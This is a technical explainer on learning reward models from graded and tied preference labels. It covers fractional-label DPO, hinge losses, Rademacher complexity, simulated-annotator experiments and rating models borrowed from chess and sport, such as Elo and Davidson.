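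For the running pair, the target is again s = ln 4. If β is 1, training has to multiply the ratio of the language model's probability of writing the first response to its probability of writing the second by 4. If β is 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Small changes in the probability of each word or word fragment are enough to produce a factor this large, because a response's probability is the product of many such probabilities.

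Learning p accurately doesn't always produce better writing. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares ordinary DPO with conservative DPO, which uses the fractional-label loss. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to see a film, conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting which of two plans a judge would prefer. But the plans it wrote beat those of a reference model, PaLM 2-L, 76% of the time, while ordinary DPO's plans did so 83% of the time. Against GPT-4's plans, conservative DPO won 36% of the time and ordinary DPO 66%.

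The researchers blame a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. Suppose β is 1 and the language model originally wrote the second response of the running pair ten times as often as the first. Training to the correct reward difference multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by four, but the second is still 2.5 times as likely as the first. A program that always outputs the most probable text would still choose the less popular response. Binary labels that drive s higher can prevent this by exaggerating the preference.

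The evidence is more limited than the gap on plans suggests. On a dataset about harmless responses, the two methods beat PaLM 2-L at almost the same rate (75.0% and 75.4%), and on summaries of Reddit posts the conservative version was slightly ahead. PaLM 2-L also supplied the labels and judged the results, so the comparison used no human preferences.

The researchers' alternative replaces the loss with −ln σ((2Z − 1)s), which ignores ties and reduces the influence of weak preferences. It produced better plans than either version of DPO, but it estimates a different quantity. Of the hundred people who answered on the three-label form, 70 chose "better", 10 chose "worse" and 20 chose a tie. The ties have no effect, so the prediction is 70/80 = 0.875, which is the value of p when the undecided are left out. Because this loss isn't linear in Z, sets of labels with the same average can lead to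 different predictions.

### A linear loss that cannot learn p

Linearity in Z isn't enough to recover p, as the hinge loss shows. This loss, which is common in classification, penalises a model until the preferred response leads by a chosen margin, C. Liu and colleagues extend it to graded labels:

H(s, Z) = Z max(0, C − s) + (1 − Z) max(0, C + s)

The expected hinge loss also depends only on the average label, so under the unbiasedness condition we can replace Z with p. The slope is then −p for s below −C, 1 − 2p between −C and C, and 1 − p above C. If p is strictly between 0.5 and 1, the first two slopes are negative and the last is positive, so the minimum is always at s = C.

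Liu and colleagues set C to 2. For the running pair, the expected hinge loss is 2.0 at s = 0, 1.17 at the correct difference of 1.39, 0.8 at s = 2 and 1.0 at s = 3. The minimum is at s = 2, and it would also be there if p were 0.55 or 0.99. With enough data and flexibility, the model therefore learns which response the majority prefers but not how large that majority is. Graded labels that meet the unbiasedness condition can't help, because they leave the expected loss curve unchanged.

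*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) traces the problem to the corner in the hinge loss, where the slope changes abruptly. A range of probabilities can share a minimum at a corner, so the minimum no longer identifies p. Squaring each of the two hinge penalties removes the corner. The expected loss is then lowest at s = C(2p − 1), which is 1.2 for the running pair with C = 2, and a developer can calculate p = 0.8 from that score. The paper also describes a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds ordinary hinge, which can recover probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 but can't distinguish 0.8 from 0.99.

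A hinge-trained model may still rank responses well, which is enough for choosing the best of several. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, it did somewhat worse than a model trained with the fractional-label loss. To recover p, a loss must be linear in Z and reach its minimum at a different point for each value of p.

### Why less noisy labels can reduce overfitting

Since the expected loss is the same for every labelling pattern that meets the condition, any advantage of graded labels must come from having limited data. Liu and colleagues study this advantage through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training pair, and let ε be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model in the set whose losses best match the coins, with high losses on heads and low losses on tails. For n training pairs, the complexity is

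R = E[max over models of (1/n) Σ εᵢ L(sᵢ, Zᵢ)]

The expectation is over coin tosses and training sets. The coins have nothing to do with the responses, so a high R means the set is flexible enough to fit patterns that aren't real. R matters because it appears in a standard bound on a model's error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

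With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.017. That form assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the fractional-label loss has no upper limit unless the developer caps the reward difference. If the capped loss can still exceed 1, the last term would be larger.

Liu and colleagues call a label Z a "hierarchical expectation" of a noisier label, Z′, if the two can be paired so that the average of Z′, given Z, is Z. Z′ can always be a binary label. In the running example, under nearest-values labelling, 60 people in a hundred answer "better" and 40 answer "same". Suppose each "better" is recorded as 1, and a coin toss turns each "same" into 1 for heads or 0 for tails. On average, this gives 80 ones and 20 zeros, the same distribution as binary labels. A binary label therefore has the same distribution as a graded label with this extra noise added, even though real annotators don't toss coins.

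A small example shows how the noise affects R. Suppose there is one training pair and the set contains two models, with s = ln 4 and s = −ln 4. If the label is 1, their losses are 0.22 and 1.61. The score is 1.61 on heads, from the larger loss, and −0.22 on tails, from the smaller, so the average is 0.69. If the label is 0.5, both models have a loss of 0.92. The score is then 0.92 on heads and −0.92 on tails, and the average is zero because choosing a different model for each coin result doesn't change the loss.

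The general argument, Theorem 4.9, rests on Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one that is straight or curves upwards, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Fix the responses and the coin tosses. For any one model, the sum in R is a straight-line function of each label. The maximum over models is the upper edge of many such functions, and that edge is always convex. In the tiny example with heads, it is a V shape, with a height of 1.61 at labels 0 and 1 and 0.92 at label 0.5. Replacing noisy labels with their conditional means therefore can't raise the maximum. Averaging over coins and training sets gives

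R(graded labels) ≤ R(binary labels)

whenever both kinds of label meet the unbiasedness condition. By the same argument, R would be no larger still if every label were p itself. The theorem also applies to DPO and to the hinge loss.

### The limits of the theorem

Liu and colleagues title the corollary about binary labels "Ordinal feedback always better than binary", which is stronger than what they prove. The inequality is weak, meaning that the two sides can be equal. In the tiny example, R works out to 0.69 times the average of |2Z − 1|, which gives these values for the running pair:

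| Labels for p = 0.8 | R in the two-model example |
|---|---|
| Extremes only (binary) | 0.69 |
| 10% "worse", 20% "same", 70% "better" | 0.55 |
| Nearest values, three labels | 0.42 |
| Nearest values, five labels | 0.42 |
| p itself | 0.42 |

Moving from binary to three labels reduces R by 40% if annotators use the nearest values. Adding two more labels or revealing p doesn't change R further. These numbers would differ for another set of models, and the theorem doesn't predict the size of the reduction.

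The theorem establishes that, for the same number of labels, making them less noisy in this way never worsens the upper bound on the error. R is only one term in that bound, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The bound may be uninformative for a network that can memorise its training labels, because R is then large for both graded and binary labels. A smaller R also isn't evidence that a reward model has learned the right probabilities, since the hinge loss meets the theorem's conditions but can't recover p.

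A form with more options is not necessarily better either. Suppose one group of annotators has five options but uses only "better" and "worse", while another has three options and follows nearest-values labelling. The five-option group produces binary labels, with a variance of 0.16 for the running pair, compared with 0.06 for the other group. The three-option labels are finer by the theorem's standard, because "hierarchical expectation" depends on the answers people give, not on the number of options.

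More options can add noise even if everyone uses the nearest values. For a pair with p = 0.5, everyone answers "same" on a three-label form, and the variance is zero. On a four-label form with values of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, people have to split between "slightly worse" and "slightly better", and the variance is 0.0625. More options are sure to help only if the new form keeps all the old values and annotators use the nearest values on both forms.

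Some labelling patterns can't be ranked against each other. Suppose, for the running pair, 30% of people answer "better", 65% "slightly better" and 5% "slightly worse". The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.029, about half that of nearest-values labelling with three labels. Yet neither pattern is a noisier version of the other. The five-label pattern includes answers of 0.25, which can't be an average of labels worth 0.5 and 1, and the three-label pattern has too much variance to be an average of the five-label answers. Theorem 4.9 therefore doesn't apply to this comparison, even though the five-label answers would give a more precise estimate of p.

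Liu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a teacher model on ordinary labels and then a student model on the teacher's predicted probabilities, or soft labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a reward model as the teacher and a language model as the student. Its results were similar to DPO's when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased. A soft label is the conditional mean of a hard label drawn from it, so the theorem shows that training on soft labels gives an R no larger than training on hard labels drawn from them. To compare soft labels with the original data, Liu and colleagues must assume that the teacher's predictions would average to the true probabilities over repeated training runs. They acknowledge that predictions usually lean towards the labels in the teacher's own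 training data. A teacher that memorised every label would satisfy the assumption without helping the student, because its soft labels would be the original labels.

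## Experiments with simulated graded labels

Liu and colleagues used simulated annotators to measure how much graded labels improve a real reward model. The theorem about Rademacher complexity doesn't give the size of this improvement. With simulated annotators, p was known for every pair, which is almost never the case in human data.

### A reward model in place of the population

The response pairs come from a public preference collection by the AI company Skywork. A large reward model with 27 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, stands in for the population. As the instructions for Liu and colleagues' code explain, this model annotates the whole dataset before any training starts. It scores both responses of each pair, and the simulation sets

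p = σ((score of the first response − score of the second) / T), with T = 20/3

A lead of 9.24 points therefore gives p = σ(1.39) = 0.8, as in the running example. Without the division by T, the same lead would give 0.9999. T controls how divided the simulated population is. Graded labels have little noise to remove when nearly everyone agrees, so the size of their benefit depends partly on the choice of T.

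Liu and colleagues then drew labels by nearest-values labelling from three sets of values: 0 and 1 for binary labels, 0, 0.5 and 1 for three levels, and 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for five. In a fourth condition, the label was p itself. On the five-level form, every simulated annotator calls the first response of the running pair "slightly better", because that label is worth exactly 0.8. For most other pairs some noise remains:

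| p | Variance, binary | Variance, three levels | Variance, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.228 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

Liu and colleagues trained two reward models five times each on every kind of label. Both were much smaller than the reward model that supplied the labels. One started from a Llama model with a billion parameters and the other from a small Gemma model.

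The experiments test the small model in two ways. The in-distribution test uses held-out pairs from the Skywork data and measures how often the small model favours the same response as the large one. The out-of-distribution test is RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. RewardBench has its own answer key, so a model can't do well merely by copying the quirks of the 27-billion-parameter model.

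### More levels gave better accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Accuracy on RewardBench rose as the labels became finer, except that the Gemma model did equally well with three levels and five:

| Training labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact p | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a "same" option produced about two thirds of the total gain for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. This fits the variances above, where going from two levels to three removes more than half of the noise in each row. Five-level labels came within about a point of exact probabilities, so on this evidence a developer would gain little from offering dozens of options.

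On held-out Skywork pairs, accuracy differed between the kinds of label by only about as much as it differed between repeated runs. The paper's abstract reports better learning both in and out of distribution, but the accuracy figures clearly support only the out-of-distribution claim, which concerns RewardBench. This fits the theory poorly, because the error bound based on Rademacher complexity applies to new pairs from the same source as the training data and gives no guarantee for a different benchmark such as RewardBench, where the clearest gain appeared.

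One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. A model that predicts 0.55 for the running pair counts as correct, and so does one that predicts 0.99. Better estimates of p could therefore leave in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with the hinge loss and found the same order of scores on RewardBench, from 75.8% with binary labels to 78.0% with exact p. The gain from binary to three levels was 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

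### Changing the share of ties

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 samples and varied the proportion labelled "same" from 0% to 100%. They concluded that including some ties helps. The accuracy figures are more mixed:

| Ties in the training data | Llama, Skywork pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, Skywork pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
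| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

On the Skywork pairs, models trained on every mixture with ties scored higher than those trained without ties, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. On RewardBench, Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, while Gemma did slightly worse with 50% or 75% ties than with none. Repeated runs varied by as much as 1.8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

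Because the total number of labels was fixed, each added tie replaced a definite answer. A developer who has already paid for the labels has an easier choice, since keeping the ties doesn't mean giving up other data. Even with 75% ties, which left only 8,192 definite answers, accuracy was close to the level reached with all 32,768.

Training only on ties failed, as expected from the loss function. If every label is 0.5, a model minimizes its loss by giving all responses the same score. Both models ended with a loss of 0.693, or ln 2, which is the loss from predicting 0.5 for every pair. Any score differences that remained carried no useful information about quality.

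### What discarding ties does to the probability

The largest effect of ties is on the loss, which Liu and colleagues measured by comparing the small model's predicted probabilities with the known p of held-out pairs. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.693 a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every pair. Yet the same models ranked more than 92% of the pairs correctly.

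Nearest-values labelling probably explains the contrast. For the running pair on the three-level form, 60% of simulated annotators answer "better", 40% answer "same" and nobody answers "worse". If the developer discards the ties, every remaining label favours the first response, and the data imply that p is 1 instead of 0.8. The same happens to any pair with p above 0.5, even 0.51, so the remaining labels identify the majority's choice but not the size of the majority.

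When all labels are 1, s has no upper limit, so the final scores depend on how far training happens to push them. For the running pair, a loss of 1.04 corresponds to a reward difference of about 5.2 and a prediction of 99.5%. A loss of 6.48 corresponds to a difference of about 32, which puts the predicted chance of a dissenting annotator at practically zero.

The other mixtures allow a rough check of this explanation. Suppose every pair had p = 0.9. The natural share of ties would then be 20%, and any other share would shift the average label away from 0.9. For example, a training set with half ties and half "better" has an average of 0.75. A model that learned these averages exactly would have the following losses:

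| Ties in the training data | Average label if p = 0.9 | Expected loss | Llama's loss | Gemma's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | no limit | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The value 0.9 is a guess that matches Llama's loss at 25% ties, but the same value also brings the calculation close to Llama's losses at 50% and 75%. Real pairs have many different values of p, so the fit may be partly luck. Gemma's losses don't fit the calculation between 25% and 75% ties. They are higher than Llama's, even though Gemma ranks the pairs more accurately, and it isn't clear why.

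These losses don't seem comparable with those Liu and colleagues report for their main experiment. They are useful for comparing one share of ties with another, but not for determining whether a model learns p better from, say, data with 25% ties than from five-level labels.

Discarding ties would usually distort the estimated probability less with human annotators, because some of them disagree with the majority. In the earlier example of a hundred people, 10 answered "worse", so dropping the ties raises the apparent probability only to 87.5%. It reaches 100% only if nobody picks the less popular response outright.

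### Why ties might help on unfamiliar pairs

A reward model can learn to rely on spurious features, such as length, that predict the preferred response in its training data but don't themselves make a response better. Theoretical work on direct preference optimisation suggests that ties can reduce this reliance. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes two ways it can arise. Winning responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with real differences in quality and so predict the winner indirectly. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because both patterns exist in the population the data come from.

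A tie can help if the two responses are equally good but differ in the spurious feature, for example if one is twice as long as the other. A label of 0.5 pushes their reward difference towards zero, which the model can reach only by giving length no weight. *Selective Tie Learning* cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that adding such ties makes a model trained by direct preference optimisation rely less on spurious features.

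This could explain why adding a "same" option helped more on RewardBench than on the Skywork pairs, where relying on features such as length still works. But the ties in the theory are specially built pairs of equal quality. In the simulation, 40% of labels for the pair in the running example are "same", although one response is clearly more popular. Only pairs with p close to 0.5 resemble the ties in the proof. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their models relied less on length or any other feature, and they leave the benefit of ties as a question for future work.

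### A best case for graded labels

The simulated labels satisfy the unbiasedness condition because Liu and colleagues generated them with a rule that guarantees it. The experiments therefore measure how much graded labels help when the condition holds and the noise is as low as the condition allows, but they can't test whether human labels satisfy it. Real annotators who use the extremes more often should produce a smaller gain, and if their average label differs from p, graded labels could do worse than binary ones.

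The simulation is also favourable because it calculates p as the sigmoid of a difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. A small model that learned the right scores would predict every p correctly. The preferences of a human population may not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

A fairer test of the condition would use human labels instead of simulated ones and keep the same pairs, small models, loss and binary-label baseline. Some follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 comes close to this. Afsharrad and colleagues trained on human labels with fractional values and got mixed results, but their benchmark tables compare this method with other uses of preference strength and include no model trained on plain binary labels.

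Kaufmann and colleagues compared their method, ResponseRank, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry baseline on MultiPref, which has four human judgments per pair. ResponseRank ranks comparisons by preference strength, without assigning each label a value between 0 and 1. When they took strength from the annotators' own words ("significantly" or "slightly" better), RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). When they took it from agreement between annotators, accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Response time, another possible sign of strength, worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also spent time filling in categories and justifications.

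The gap between 0.6 and 3.0 points matters for the unbiasedness condition. Agreement among four people is direct, if rough, evidence of p, whereas "slightly better" records how one person felt. Kaufmann and colleagues also attribute the weak result to noise in self-reported strength and to their method, which can learn from strength only when the labels being ranked differ, which they often don't. The result is a reason to be cautious about stated strength, but it doesn't refute the fractional-label loss.

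A developer could repeat the simulation with people by using vote shares as labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a reward model on the observed share of annotators who prefer a response, rather than on the majority label. If three of four people choose the first response, the label is 0.75. The unbiasedness condition holds by definition, as it does with single binary labels. For the running pair, the variance of the share is 0.16/4 = 0.04, lower than with three simulated levels. The developer could compare training on these shares with training on one vote picked at random from each four. This would test the benefit of less noisy labels on human data. However, annotation would cost four times as much, and the test wouldn't show that one person's "slightly better" is worth 0.75.

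Checking that requires graded answers and forced choices from many people about the same items. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, collected the graded answers but not the forced choices. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used some people's answers to predict the distribution of answers among the others. To reach the same accuracy as a simple average pulled towards a prior guess, a trained predictor needed answers from about 44% fewer people on a five-point version of the scale and about 54% fewer on the full scale. With binary answers, it had almost no advantage. So graded answers from real people do contain extra information about what others will answer. But they derived the binary answers from the 11-point ones, so the data can't show how the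 same people would have chosen if the form had offered only two options.

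## Models in which each label counts as a score

Chess has a three-label scale of its own. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the same values that a developer might give to "better", "same" and "worse". Arpad Elo devised a way to turn these points into ratings in the late 1950s, and the world chess federation (FIDE) later adopted it. After each game, a player's rating changes by

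K × (score − expected score)

where K sets the size of the step. The expected score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two ratings, on a scale where a lead of 241 points gives 0.8. With K = 20, a player with that lead gains 4 points for a win, loses 6 for a draw and loses 16 for a loss. A reward model that predicts 0.8 gets pushes in the same proportions from "better", "same" and "worse", because the slope of the fractional-label loss is also the prediction minus the label.

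### The probabilities behind half a point

Elo's method uses draws but gives no probability for them. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which probabilities would justify it. Let p be the expected score, σ(s). Each Elo update is then a step towards the maximum likelihood for a model with

P(win) = p²

P(draw) = 2p(1 − p)

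P(loss) = (1 − p)²

A win contributes 2 ln p to the log-likelihood, a loss contributes 2 ln(1 − p), and a draw contributes ln p + ln(1 − p) + ln 2. Apart from ln 2, which doesn't depend on the ratings, a draw's contribution is half of a win's plus half of a loss's.

In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards (2025) pictures this model as a game made up of two hidden contests, each of which the first player wins with probability p. Winning both is a win, and winning only one is a draw. For the running pair, 64% of annotators would answer "better", 32% "same" and 4% "worse". The average label is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so the unbiasedness condition holds.

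Szczecinski and Djebbi warn that σ(s) in Elo ratings is often misread as the chance of winning, which it is only when there are no draws. With draws, σ(s) is the expected score, and the chance of winning in this model is σ(s)². Similarly, if a reward model is trained on ties, a prediction of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of annotators would answer "better".

### Davidson's model of ties

The squared probabilities are a special case of a model that Davidson published in 1970. It makes the chance of a draw proportional to the geometric mean of the other two chances:

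P(draw) = κ √(P(win) × P(loss))

On the scale used here, wins, draws and losses occur in the proportions e^(2s) : κe^s : 1. Setting κ to 0 removes draws and leaves the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward difference of 2s. Setting κ to 2 gives Elo's hidden model, because the proportions then add up to e^(2s) + 2e^s + 1, the square of e^s + 1. Two equal players draw a fraction κ/(2 + κ) of their games, or half when κ = 2.

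In most sports, far fewer than half of games are drawn. Over ten seasons of English Premier League football, about a quarter were, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. Szczecinski and Djebbi used ratings to forecast the second half of each season and found that forecasts with κ = 2 were particularly poor. But when they kept the ordinary Elo ratings and changed κ to 1 only for the forecasts, the results were nearly as good as with κ = 0.7 throughout. The average loss over the ten seasons was 0.98 with the ordinary ratings and κ = 1, 0.97 with κ = 0.7 throughout, and 0.95 for probabilities from a bookmaker's odds. The wrong assumption about draws made the forecasts worse but did little harm to the ratings. This is encouraging for reward models, because developers usually want the scores and not a forecast of how many annotators will call a tie.

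Estimating κ from the data can change the scores in an undesirable way. Edwards compares two players who meet 72 times. If the first wins 48 games and loses 24, Davidson's model puts their relative strength at 2 to 1. If the first wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the points are again 48 to 24, but the estimate is 4 to 1 because only the wins and losses affect it. One win and four draws would give an infinite ratio. For the earlier hundred people (70 "better", 20 "same", 10 "worse"), the ratio is 7 to 1, the same as if the developer had discarded the ties.

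Edwards therefore proposes an alternative in which relative strength equals the ratio of expected scores, while Davidson's formula still sets the number of draws. The average label is then σ(s) for every κ. With κ = 0.7, the pair in the running example would get about 70.5% "better", 19.0% "same" and 10.5% "worse", close to the labels the hundred people gave.

Edwards found that estimating this model's strengths and κ together by maximum likelihood can put the strengths in the wrong order. In an example with three players and 100 games between each pair, a player who scored 136 points got a lower strength than one who scored 131. Edwards instead fixes κ at 2 while estimating the strengths, then holds the strengths constant and estimates κ from the number of draws. With preference labels, a developer could similarly train the reward model on the fractional-label loss and model the frequency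 of ties afterwards, if at all.

A single κ may not be enough for that second step. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) analyses US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019 with a model in which the chance of a draw depends on the average strength of the two players. By analogy, two excellent responses might tie more often than two poor ones with the same reward difference. This variation in ties would not bias the fractional-label loss as long as the average label stayed correct.

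### More labels as more votes

Edwards's two hidden contests extend easily to forms with more labels. Suppose each annotator's label is the average of n independent yes/no votes, where each vote is a "yes" for the first response with probability p. The possible label values are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. If k votes are "yes", Z = k/n, and the binomial distribution gives

P(Z = k/n) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

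where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. The log-likelihood is

ln C(n, k) + n[Z ln p + (1 − Z) ln(1 − p)]

The expression in square brackets is the fractional-label loss with its sign reversed. The log-likelihood is therefore −n times the loss, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the reward model, so minimising the loss and maximising the likelihood give the same scores.

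A form with five evenly spaced labels corresponds to four votes:

| Label | Value | Share if p = 0.8 | Share if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 41.0% | 6.25% |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 41.0% | 25% |
| Same | 0.5 | 15.4% | 37.5% |
| Slightly worse | 0.25 | 2.6% | 25% |
| Worse | 0 | 0.2% | 6.25% |

Each annotator acts as if they had polled four members of the population and reported the result, so one graded label carries as much information about p as four binary choices. For the running pair, the variance is 0.16/4 = 0.04, compared with 0.01 for nearest-values labelling and 0.16 if annotators use only the two extreme labels.

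The unbiasedness condition that Liu and colleagues assume fixes only the average label, but the voting model fixes the frequency of every label, so real label counts could refute the model. The hundred people's answers on the three-label form clearly do. They gave 70 answers of "better", 20 of "same" and 10 of "worse", which average 0.8. For that average, the model predicts 64, 32 and 4, and a departure this large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. A refusal that splits people evenly between "better" and "worse" would fit the model even less well, because the model puts most answers near the middle when p = 0.5.

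Under the voting model, the distribution of labels for a single pair should have one peak, or two equal neighbouring ones. A histogram of labels from a whole dataset isn't enough to test this, because it mixes pairs with high and low p and can therefore have peaks on both sides. HelpSteer3's labels cluster around "better" in both directions, which is compatible with the voting model.

Labels from two people for each pair would allow a better test. Half the squared difference between their labels is an unbiased estimate of the variance for that pair. On the five-label form, the voting model limits this variance to p(1 − p)/4, which is never more than 0.0625. If the average estimate over many pairs were clearly above 0.0625, the model could not fit the data for any values of p.

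### Why no other process fits the loss exactly

It is natural to ask whether some other way of choosing labels would also make the fractional-label loss an exact likelihood. For a finite set of labels, the answer is no. Suppose the log-likelihood is −c times the loss, plus a constant for each label, where c is any positive number. The probability of a label with value z must then have the form

P(Z = z) = w(z) e^(czs) / (1 + e^s)^c

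where w(z) is a weight that doesn't depend on s. The probabilities have to add up to 1 for every reward difference. Writing x for e^s, this means

Σ w(z) x^(cz) = (1 + x)^c

The left side has a finite number of terms, one per label. The right side, expanded in powers of x, is finite only if c is a whole number n. The expansion of (1 + x)^n contains the powers 0, 1, 2, …, n with weights C(n, k). Matching the two sides term by term, the label values must be 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 and their weights must be C(n, k), which is the voting model again.

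Because the five values in Liu and colleagues' simulation (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) are not evenly spaced, the loss can't be an exact likelihood for any process that uses all of them. It also isn't an exact likelihood for nearest-values labelling, even on a form with three or more evenly spaced labels. Their method doesn't need an exact likelihood, though, because the loss can serve as a quasi-likelihood for any process that meets the unbiasedness condition.

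FIFA rates national football teams with Elo's formula but gives 0.75 points for winning a penalty shoot-out. Szczecinski and Djebbi advise against changing scores in this way, because the new numbers may not correspond to any probability model. Their warning is right for forecasting results but too strict for estimating ratings, where 0.75 would do no harm if average scores still matched the expected ones. FIFA would have to check that against results, because there is no reason to expect it from the formula alone.

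### Letting the data set the scores

The adjacent-categories model drops the requirement that labels behave like votes. It keeps the idea that each label has a score z, and gives the label a probability proportional to

w(z) e^(czs)

The weight w(z) controls how common the label z is when the two responses are equally good, and c sets the scale of s. For any two labels, the log-odds are a constant plus c times s times the difference between their scores. As the first response improves relative to the second, the log-odds of "better" against "worse" rise twice as fast as the log-odds of "better" against "same", because the scores of "better" and "worse" differ by 1 and those of "better" and "same" differ by 0.5. Davidson's model is the version with three labels.

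*G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) uses this model to account for the margin of victory in sport. It sorts results into classes such as strong win, weak win, draw, weak loss and strong loss. The slope of the log-likelihood is again proportional to the score minus the expected score, so the update has the same form as Elo's. Threshold models, including Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties, don't give such a simple update rule.

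A strong win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a strong loss 0, but the score of a weak win has to be estimated from data. One method searches for the value that makes past results most likely. The other needs only the frequency of each class, and compares how much home advantage affects weak and strong wins. In five Premier League seasons, home teams had weak wins, by one goal, in 21.9% of games and away teams in 15.0%, a ratio of 1.46. For strong wins, by two or more goals, the figures were 24.8% and 12.7%, a ratio of 1.95. Home advantage therefore shifts the log-odds by 0.38 for a weak win and 0.67 for a strong one. The first shift is 57% of the second, so a weak win scores 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.78 on the scale from 0 to 1.

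| Largest margin that counts as a weak win | Score from frequencies | Score from optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Premier League, 1 goal | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Premier League, 2 goals | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Premier League, 3 goals | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| NFL, 5 points | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| NFL, 10 points | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| NFL, 15 points | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The estimates for American football's National Football League (NFL) are mostly lower than those for the Premier League. The evenly spaced value of 0.75 lies within the overall range, but the two methods' estimates differ by up to 0.1 for the same games. The frequency method also cannot be applied directly to preference labels when a developer randomises the order of the responses, because there is then no equivalent of home advantage. Without that advantage, both ratios are close to 1 and both shifts are close to zero, and Szczecinski notes that the formula then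 fails.

Using the margin of victory improved forecasts slightly. Szczecinski estimated the scores from five seasons and tested them on the second halves of the next five. In the NFL, going from three classes to seven raised the share of correct forecasts from 63.8% to 66.6%, or 18 more games out of 640. In the Premier League, the share fell from 54.4% to 53.9%, or five fewer games out of 950, although the average loss improved from 0.974 to 0.968. Football is probably a favourable case, because goals and points are objective and an annotator's "slightly better" is a less reliable measure of margin.

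### The generalised Bradley-Terry family

Labels can also be continuous, for example when people move a slider. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of models that covers both discrete and continuous labels. A developer first specifies the root law, which is the distribution of answers people would give when comparing two equally good items. For any other pair, the developer multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The factor grows with both the answer and the score difference. The root law has the same role as the weights w(z). If it gives the answers 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, the result is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

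In this family, the average label is a known function of s, but not necessarily the sigmoid. Suppose people use all five labels equally often when two responses are equally good, and let c = 4. If s = ln 2, each label is twice as common as the one below it. The shares, from "worse" to "better", are 3.2%, 6.5%, 12.9%, 25.8% and 51.6%, and the average label is 0.79. For the same s, the voting model gives an average of 0.67, which is the sigmoid of ln 2.

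Rescaling s can't remove the discrepancy. If the average labels followed a sigmoid on some other scale, doubling s would square the odds, raising them from 3.8 to 14.2, but in this model they rise only to 11.2.

The family's losses are still linear in Z. For the five equally common labels, the loss is

ln(1 + e^s + e^(2s) + e^(3s) + e^(4s)) − 4Zs

plus a constant. Its expected value is lowest where the model's average label equals the observed one. If the unbiasedness condition holds, a developer can therefore recover p from such a model, but only by using the model's own formula for the average. Applying the sigmoid to s out of habit would turn 0.79 into 0.67. The choice of root law also affects which sets of pairs a single list of scores can fit, because the formula has to be right for A against B, B against C and A against C at once.

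Fageot and colleagues prove three results for models in the family when combined with a Gaussian prior, which penalises scores far from zero:

- The penalised loss is strongly convex, so there is exactly one best set of scores and standard methods find it quickly.
- The scores are monotone. If someone changes an answer in favour of A and everything else stays the same, A's estimated score rises.
- When the labels have an upper and lower limit, a single comparison has limited influence. On a scale from −1 to 1, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most 4√2 times the prior variance.

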